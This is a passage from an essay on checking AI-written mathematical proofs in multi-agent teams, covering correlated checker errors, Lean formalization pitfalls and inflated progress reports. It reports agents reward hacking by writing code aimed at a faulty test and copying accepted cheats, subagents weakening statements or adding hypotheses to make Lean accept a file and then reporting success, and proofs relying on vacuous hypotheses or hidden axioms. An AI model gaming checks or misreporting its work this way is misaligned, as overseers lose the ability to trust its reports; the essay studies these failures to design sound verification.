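Real checkers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of wrong proofs are persuasive enough to fool every checker, and each checker also passes a few of the others at random, which brings its total to 10%:

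| Approvals | Independent errors | Some proofs fool everyone | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 45% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 12.8% | 8.3% |

In the middle column, requiring a third approval makes the results slightly worse. Nearly all the wrong proofs that pass two checkers are the persuasive ones, so the third checker removes hardly any of them, but it still rejects one correct proof in ten.

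Current checkers achieve rates not far from the 90% and 10%. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), three AI graders judged 137 proofs of research-level problems in number theory. They passed about 72% of the right proofs and 12% of the wrong or incomplete ones, so one approval multiplied the odds that a proof was right by about six. When the graders first summarised the proof and its supporting code and compared the two, those figures fell to 64% and 8%, and an approval multiplied the odds by about eight. Older models did much worse. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of flawed university-level proofs, so its approval could multiply the odds by at most 2.6.

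### When many wrong proofs reach the checker

A low false acceptance rate can still be too high for a large team. OpenAI let its root agent run up to 64 agents at once on the cycle double cover conjecture. If 64 agents each submit a wrong proof to a checker that passes 5% of wrong proofs, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. With a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, it is about 6%. But if 10,000 agents each submit a wrong proof, even this stricter checker will pass about ten, and the chance that it passes none is about 1 in 22,000.

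This calculation assumes that the checker's errors on different proofs are independent. If all 64 agents made the same mistake, the checker would tend to pass all the proofs or none, and the chance of a false acceptance would be closer to 5%. But if the checker did pass them, the orchestrator would receive dozens of approved proofs and might take their agreement as confirmation. OpenAI's prompt reduced that risk by starting the agents on different approaches.

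More attempts can't make up for a weak checker either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that makes N independent attempts at one problem and submits a random one of those the checker accepts. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the system succeeds with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

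As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a/s, the checker's precision. In the example above, a is 0.009 and s is 0.108, so the success rate can never exceed 8.3%, even if thousands of the system's attempts are right.

### How often models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to measure, because two models that both get a question wrong can still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

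A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member when models agree on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, including most of the questions the vote got wrong.

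Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When ρ is 0 this is n, and when ρ is 1 it is 1. For anything in between, it never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from the questions, because "right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, who were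 often divided.

Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did, so using checkers from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

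Mixing strong and weak models helped more, though the benefit was limited. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok had reached 93.3% without the other models. The effective number measures only how much the judges' errors overlap, so an orchestrator that maximised it could end up with a diverse panel of inaccurate checkers.

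### Repeated checks and different checks

All of these tests involved choosing between answers. A single valid objection is enough to invalidate a proof, so many systems, including QED, accept a proof only if every check passes it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) argues for this rule. A majority vote could overrule the one check that found the error.

The rule helps only if a later check finds something that the earlier ones missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One check by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors. Repeating the check and pooling the objections found almost nothing more.

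The researchers then had the model rewrite each proof as a set of self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check each block separately. A single round found 66% of the errors, and repeats raised this to 71%. Changing how the model read the proof therefore helped more than asking it again. The sample is small, and on competition problems repeated checks were more useful.

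*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) found a similar pattern in 21 proofs, 10 of which were invalid. An ordinary check caught 8 of the invalid proofs. The two it missed looked rigorous but made false claims about mathematics the model didn't know, and a second check of the same kind could easily have missed them too. A stricter procedure, in which the model had to write out each step in detail and justify every outside theorem, rejected all 10. It also failed to verify three valid proofs, because the model didn't know some conventions that specialists leave unstated.

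The best evidence for adding checkers comes from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes an Olympiad system built on Nemotron, NVIDIA's open model. The developers compared panels of three versions of the model: the original release, one fine-tuned on examples and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each version judged 300 difficult proofs eight times, and the developers treated an independent jury's scores as the correct answers.

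| Panel | Passes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three versions | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The fine-tuned version passed eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-trained version caught six of them. This counts against the critics, because both checkers were versions of the same model. Different training had evidently led them to miss different errors. The original version was more lenient, and adding its eight judgements removed two right proofs and no wrong ones. One proof passed all 24 judgements even though a counterexample refutes its answer.

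Rejecting so many correct proofs mostly caused delay here, because a rejected proof stayed in the pool, where the system could revise it or submit it as a last resort. In some other settings, it would be a serious drawback.

Two checks by human experts also favour the supporters. An and colleagues report that in later runs of QED, a verifier based on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, and a proof needed two of three separate votes to pass. An author reviewed ten of the accepted proofs and found them all correct. These samples are too small to rule out a substantial error rate. If one accepted proof in seven were wrong, 17 correct ones in a row would still occur about 7% of the time. But the results show that a panel drawn from one model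 can be useful.

An orchestrator could measure how often its own checkers miss the same errors by planting proofs with known errors. Suppose two checkers each pass 10 of 100 wrong proofs. If their mistakes were independent, there would be about one proof that both pass. If there are six, the second checker's approval adds much less evidence than it seems to.

### Whether models go easy on their own work

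Checkers may also favour proofs from their own model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models leaned towards accepting wrong solutions written by themselves or by a model from the same family. Checkers from other families helped more, especially when their own solutions differed most from those of the model they were checking. Outside mathematics, six models in *Verification Mirage* (2026) answered questions about medical images, then judged their own and one another's wrong answers. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

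Hiding the author's name does little to reduce this bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, found that it removed only about 8%. A model presumably favors an argument because it would have produced a similar one, and that similarity remains when the name is hidden.

The evidence on whether models favour their own proofs is mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) presents a grader based on OpenAI's o3 that made more errors on o3's proofs than on any other model's. But these errors included marks that were too low, so they don't show favouritism. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to spot. Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for the quality of the proofs and the strictness of each judge,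 and found that models' preference for their own family was negligible.

The evidence is therefore stronger for shared mistakes than for favouritism. Using a checker from a different model family still makes sense when a good one is available, but even a checker that doesn't favour the author's work can have the same gap in its knowledge.

### How one accepted cheat spreads through a team

Agents that start with different opinions can lose their independence by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They had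 instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test to pass it.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had marked each entry accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

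The label mattered, but removing or reversing it didn't stop all agents from copying the cheat. When the record included a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, when 172 agents then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 of them cheated as well.

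Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may seem to give permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. A stuck agent can also learn from the record how to pass, which would explain why rejected cheats spread. Both could happen in a research team. Suppose the orchestrator accepts subagent A's "Lemma 1 proved" based on forty examples. Other subagents would learn that forty examples are enough. If the orchestrator rejected the claim instead, they could still learn from its entry in the shared notes how to write a similar one.

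Vaid didn't test proofs or checkers, so this is an extrapolation. The experimenters also planted the first cheat in most of the tests, and the models varied a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing one.

In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases when they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. An orchestrator can therefore limit the spread of cheating by starting new subagents for new tasks and passing on short notes instead of whole conversations. Moving rejected work out of the notes that everyone reads would probably also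 help, though Vaid didn't test this.

Warnings need to arrive early. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. A similar note inside the record had almost no effect. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. A subagent that finds a flaw in a lemma should therefore be able to message the others directly, before the orchestrator marks the lemma as proved.

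The checkers should work separately at first. A checker that sees two earlier approvals has a reason to give a third, and the orchestrator can't tell whether it agreed or just copied the others. The author should also have no contact with the checkers that cast the final vote, because of the tendency to please reviewers that Zheng and colleagues observed. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes what looks like the same problem in competition mathematics.

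Checkers can still confer after judging the work separately. In Sun and colleagues' debate system, the agents analysed each answer independently before they exchanged arguments. An orchestrator can do the same by having each checker submit a written verdict, including the step it doubts most, before it sees the other checkers' verdicts.

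## What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

The blind spots that language models share matter much less when the last checker is Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) had AI systems write correctness proofs for cryptographic software, and they argue that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) think the risk has moved to the translation between ordinary mathematics and Lean, a step the kernel can't check.

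A sound kernel accepts a proof only if the formal statement follows from the axioms. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can't establish whether that statement is the one someone meant to prove.

In a Xena blog post on November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean code. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Buzzard noted that nobody had yet answered all four for many of OpenAI's October papers, but he saw no reason to expect failures.

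### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard's example of a mismatch is a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A slip that makes a statement false is fairly harmless, because Lean will reject every attempt to prove it. The dangerous slips make a statement easier to prove than the intended one.

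An expert can usually spot either kind by reading a few lines. But if Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, the expert has much more to read. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in which the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

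Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. If a mistaken definition had left a group off the list, the classification would be false and there would be no proof. But this argument works only for mistakes that make the theorem false. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, there would be fewer groups to classify, and the proof might still go through.

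Sometimes the formal statement is fine, but the accompanying paper claims more. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, so it didn't overclaim, but an orchestrator that recorded "paper with Lean proof" would be overclaiming. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, yet thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

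No program can fully answer this first question, and AI judges have a poor record on it. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, couldn't find any without a fatal error. Newer models may do better. An orchestrator can still have an agent try to refute the statement or test it on cases with known answers. Trying to refute it would expose Buzzard's Fermat example at once. A person should then read the statement and any definitions that aren't in Mathlib.

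### A theorem about nothing

A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose a subagent has to prove the invented example's claim that every positive even number, written 2k, is the difference of two primes. It submits this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_gap (k : ℕ) (h₁ : 0 < k) (h₂ : k < 1) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p = q + 2 * k := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The second line of the theorem is exactly the claim we want. But h₁ requires k to be greater than 0 and h₂ requires it to be less than 1, and no whole number is both. The command `exfalso` changes the goal to deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, derives it. The file contains no "sorry" and needs no unusual axioms. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true whatever its conclusion, and the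 same two-line proof would work even if the conclusion were 0 = 1.

Here the contradiction is easy to see, but Lean also allows assumptions to be declared ahead of a theorem, where a reader may miss them. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that an AI could make a proof look believable by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, although such tricks had been rare. If the orchestrator has its own copy of the intended statement, comparator will detect the extra hypothesis, but it will pass the proof if that copy also contains the contradiction.

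The orchestrator can guard against that by asking for a witness, a value of k that satisfies every hypothesis. No such value exists here. The test isn't enough by itself, because if h₂ were k < 2, then k = 1 would be a witness, but the theorem would establish only that 2 is a difference of two primes. The test also makes sense only for the final theorem. A proof by contradiction reasons from impossible assumptions, such as that √2 is a fraction, so its lemmas can be vacuous and still useful.

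### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard told Anthropic that no comment on the result was possible until the code compiled, and Anthropic lent Buzzard a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard had first put the code in a sandbox because unfamiliar code can in theory delete files.

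Code that compiled last month may not compile today. At Artificial Wasteland, the newest release of Lean broke two of the 26 files. It also added the standard axiom `Classical.choice` to the axiom lists of eight theorems, although their meaning hadn't changed. An orchestrator should therefore record the exact version of Lean and compare the axioms with a list of permitted ones rather than with earlier output. The only human work this check requires is for someone other than the author to run the code.

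Buzzard's third question is whether the compiled code proves the statement everyone has read. A subagent could leave the text of the even-number theorem unchanged but redefine "prime" to include every number. The theorem would then be trivial, since 2k is the difference between 2k + 1 and 1.

A hidden axiom can have the same effect. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a way to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed its blue check marks. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that when a program requested a one-byte piece of text at an astronomically large position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof used both results to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction.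 The kernel had no bug, but the proof depended on an extra axiom that makes Lean trust compiled code, and `#print axioms` listed that axiom.

Comparator detects both tricks. A person still has to check that its trusted file contains the right theorem, which leads back to the first question.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on July 25, 2026, did exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to a missing check. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it could lose track of some inputs and never check their types. An ill-typed input in that position was enough to make the kernel accept a contradiction. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of "False", and Lean's developers pushed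 a fix within an hour.

Nanoda, the independent checker that also accepted the refutation, checked the input that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug. The proof used an input that got past both programs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar, who had AI help, believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

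`lake check --paranoid` rechecks a proof with several kernels. De Moura explains that con-leche's consistency proof doesn't cover mistakes in the compiler that builds it. The developers therefore translated con-leche into Rust, as con-ron, because the same mistake is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. People have to keep the checkers current and investigate any disagreement between them.

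### A wrong proof with a correct translation

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the theorem is as certain as mathematics gets, but the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. In their deliberately wrong proof, they factorise the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and state that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but this product equals −1, so the factorisation is wrong. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

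GPT-6 Astra was given an incorrect proof and asked to write its argument in Lean. It instead found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed that the claim is true, but did not check the argument the user had asked about.

An agent that has to keep revising until Lean accepts its code will tend to repair or replace a faulty argument, because either counts as success. This does no harm if the orchestrator wants only the theorem. But if the orchestrator keeps the original prose as a verified method and gives it to another subagent, that subagent starts with a false factorisation that appears to have been checked in Lean.

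Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which is about undoing a differential operator N on periodic functions of two variables. To control the first m derivatives of the result, the lemma requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the original function F. The corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker.

Splitting F into waves, one for each pair of integers k, shows where the difference comes from. Control of m + 4 derivatives means that the size of wave k is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Undoing N removes one of those powers, and taking m derivatives of the result removes m more. That leaves (1 + |k|)^−3, which has a finite sum over all pairs k because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, which requires control of one more derivative.

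The written step therefore looks correct. The mismatch shows only that Lean didn't check it.

The other example is a bound on a pressure term, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how far the velocities of the two solutions differ. Lean's version also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it doesn't imply the paper's bound. To prove its bound, the paper cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses an easier special case and an inequality that involves an extra derivative.

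Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem it states. Hales also includes the Navier–Stokes result in a list of formalised theorems. The formal theorem stands, but Lean does not support the written argument, at least in these two places, so that argument needs ordinary refereeing.

One reply is that OpenAI never promised more, since its code repository offers formalisations of the "results presented in" the papers. If "results" means the main theorems, OpenAI can prove them by a different route without breaking a promise, though a reader could easily take the word to include the lemmas. Another reply is to leave out the written proof. Torres points out that the Riemann hypothesis proof escapes this criticism because it came without one. But mathematicians want an argument they can understand and reuse,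 so somebody will eventually write that proof.

A third reply is to generate the prose from the finished Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues rightly answer that someone must then check this translation too, but comparing two versions of a lemma can be quick. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it identified the mismatch in just over three minutes. Their prompts pointed it to the right passage and suggested that something was wrong, so searching the whole paper would be harder. An orchestrator could run such a comparison lemma by lemma and mark which parts of a paper Lean has checked.

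Lean can't settle whether OpenAI solved the problem people cared about, because that is a dispute over what the problem should have been. OpenAI's theorem is about a fluid pushed by an outside force. De Domenico (2026), in *No, AI hasn't officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the result resolves the prize problem by establishing cases C and D of the official wording. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Lean also can't settle who deserves credit, as the mathematician Olga Holtz argued in a post listed in Torres (2026), *Navier-Stokes provenance dispute, Fields Medalists declaration, AI peer review*.

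### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that faithful translation into Lean is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

A textbook might define n as the least natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then remark that r = 1/(n + 1) satisfies (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, the definition picks out no number, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage.

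Lean doesn't check that a formal statement matches the intended one. For example, the equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0. Lean's standard function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. Many other Lean functions also return a default value when the real answer doesn't exist.

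The proof that no algorithm can always tell when to refuse uses the classic result that, for any program, we can write an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. The textbook's number then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with a device that solves the halting problem. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition gives problems arbitrarily far beyond the halting problem.

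The theorem is correct but implies little about actual papers. It rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every text in an infinite family and never answers "I don't know". A similar theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every statement of arithmetic, yet agents have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. A translator also doesn't have to decide whether n exists. It can add the hypothesis "if there is such an n", or leave the existence of n as a gap for the author to fill. Bastounis and colleagues might object that this changes the text, but the change would be visible.

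So the result is a good reason to let translators abstain, but it is weak evidence that any particular paper can't be translated. The errors in Meta's textbooks are better evidence of how hard translation is in practice.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis in a day

Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is about where the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, equals zero. Nobody needed to translate it into Lean, because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under this definition, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes s = 1 because zeta is infinite there, while a Lean function must have some value everywhere.

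Andrew Sutherland of MIT had results the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists when each check finished:

| Check | Finished on November 20 (UTC) |
|---|---|
| All 175,187 files compile without errors | 16:43 |
| The official kernel accepts every file | about 18:17 |
| Nanoda accepts the whole proof | 19:05 |
| Con-leche accepts the whole proof | 21:19 |
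| Con-leche's comparison tool matches the theorems to the trusted statements | 21:19 |
| Lean4lean, another kernel, accepts every file | about 21:55 |

For the comparison, Sutherland used a small file that imports only Mathlib and states Alpöge's five theorems, with "sorry" in place of each proof. The tool confirmed that the big library proves exactly those statements. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and another extends it to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The proofs use only the three standard axioms.

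Comparator was still running that evening, but by the next afternoon the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that it agreed with con-leche's tool. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. The checkers worked from that file, which contains no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the source could have interfered with them.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they didn't support one of its types. Lean4lean hit its step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. An orchestrator that treated every failed run as a rejection would have rejected a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so orchestrators need a separate result for "could not check".

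Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, and Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. This doesn't undermine the checks' independence, because the checkers, not Claude, produced the verdicts, and anyone can repeat them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo that reached the same result, along with an explanation of why the five formal statements mean what they should.

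Some mathematicians also want to understand the proof. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. This authority is unusually open to checking, since con-leche can recheck the Riemann proof in under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. But a recheck doesn't give anyone the understanding that Friedman gets from studying a proof. Rubinstein has started a readable guide with the help of several AI models. Its second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove, numbered so that a reader can see exactly what is missing. Lean's verification doesn't cover the guide's own argument.

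### Who should write the statement

The check went quickly largely because Mathlib's contributors, not Alpöge, wrote the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In April 2025, by contrast, Logan (2025) posted a "formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis" on the Lean forum, listing "No sorry" and "Compiles fully" among its features and inviting others to test it. A reader can't tell from either feature which statement the code proves.

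This matters more when subagents write the proofs. An agent that can edit both the statement and the proof can get the file to compile by changing either one, and changing the statement is usually easier. Without intending to deceive, it may add a hypothesis to get past an error message, find that the file now compiles, and report success. If the statement is in a file the agent can't edit, it has to prove the statement as written.

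Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers follows this rule. Reviewers vet each problem's statement before it enters the benchmark, and comparator checks the solutions. The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of open problems stated in Lean, including the Riemann hypothesis, with "sorry" in place of each proof. An orchestrator can take its target statement from such a list if the problem is on it.

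For a new problem, the orchestrator could have two agents separately translate the informal statement into Lean before either has tried to prove it, then ask a third to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If the third agent fails, the versions may differ in meaning, and a person should look at them. If it succeeds, a person should still read the statement, because both translators may have made the same mistake, such as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

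Lemmas need less human attention, because a misstated lemma can't make a fixed final theorem false, but it can still waste a lot of work. Suppose subagent A, unable to prove that n² + n + 41 is always prime, adds the hypothesis n < 40. The new lemma is true, Lean accepts it after checking forty cases, and A reports "Lemma 1 proved in Lean". Subagent B then plans its argument around the lemma and discovers the added hypothesis only when its own Lean code needs a proof that n < 40. The orchestrator could have avoided this by running comparator on Lemma 1 against the orchestrator's own statement, and by passing B the formal statement that Lean had checked instead of A's description.

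## Whether partial progress can be reported without inflation

Lean accepts subagent A's lemma for n < 40 because the lemma is true, but it may not bring the team any closer to the theorem. An orchestrator must decide which approaches get more agents long before any proof is complete, and it has little to go on except reports of partial progress. These are the easiest reports to inflate. A subagent can truthfully say "I have reduced the problem to one lemma" whether that lemma takes an afternoon to prove or is as hard as the original problem.

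The two sides disagree about whether any form of partial progress report can show how much work is left. One side would refuse such reports and count only complete proofs, while the other would accept them in a form that someone can check.

### A lemma as hard as the theorem

In an invented example, subagent F has to prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. F reports that it has reduced the conjecture to a lemma that doesn't mention primes:

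Infinitely many positive integers n have none of the forms 6ab + a + b, 6ab − a − b and 6ab + a − b, where a and b are positive integers.

F calls the lemma "a routine counting argument", and it does look like one.

The reduction is correct. Neither 6n + 1 nor 6n − 1 is divisible by 2 or 3, so each of their factors is one more or one less than a multiple of 6. If either number is composite, it therefore factorises in one of these ways:

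(6a + 1)(6b + 1) = 6(6ab + a + b) + 1

(6a − 1)(6b − 1) = 6(6ab − a − b) + 1

(6a − 1)(6b + 1) = 6(6ab + a − b) − 1

In each case n has one of the three forms. So if n has none of them, 6n − 1 and 6n + 1 are both prime.

But the same algebra works backwards. Every pair of twin primes after 3 and 5 has the form 6n − 1 and 6n + 1, and its n has none of the three forms. The lemma is therefore equivalent to the conjecture, and F has left a theorem-strength gap, a missing lemma as hard to prove as the original theorem. Suppose the orchestrator gives the lemma to subagent G, which reduces it to the claim that 6n − 1 and 6n + 1 are both prime for infinitely many n. G's step is also correct, but the two reductions together are circular, so the team is back where it started despite two successful reports.

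The orchestrator can test for this by asking another agent to derive the lemma from the conjecture. Here the derivation takes a few lines, so the lemma just restates the conjecture. If the derivation fails, the lemma may still be no easier to prove than the conjecture. Any lemma that completes the proof implies the conjecture, so a lemma that doesn't follow from the conjecture could be even harder to prove, or false.

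Small cases can expose a false lemma, as n = 40 did for subagent A's. They can't refute F's, but they can show that it is about twin primes. The first numbers with none of the three forms are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. Multiplying each by 6 gives a number between twin primes: 5 and 7, 11 and 13, 17 and 19, and so on up to 71 and 73.

The orchestrator should also ask what new idea the reduction contains. F's reduction contains only the rules for multiplying numbers. This test takes judgement, but it keeps the orchestrator from dismissing good reductions. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the modularity conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that covers far more than Fermat's equation. An orchestrator that abandoned every route ending at a lemma as hard as the theorem would have abandoned Ribet's. His reduction was valuable because it connected the problem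 to a theory with its own tools, which Wiles later used to prove the theorem.

### Four ways to write down a gap

A proof skeleton is a formal proof with its open steps marked, for example by "sorry" in Lean. Lean can confirm that the unproved lemma implies the conjecture and that nothing else is missing. *Multi-Agent Strategy for Solving Research-Level Mathematics* (Wolz, 2026) describes giving such skeletons to Aristotle, a Lean prover that can fill in a step or find a counterexample to it.

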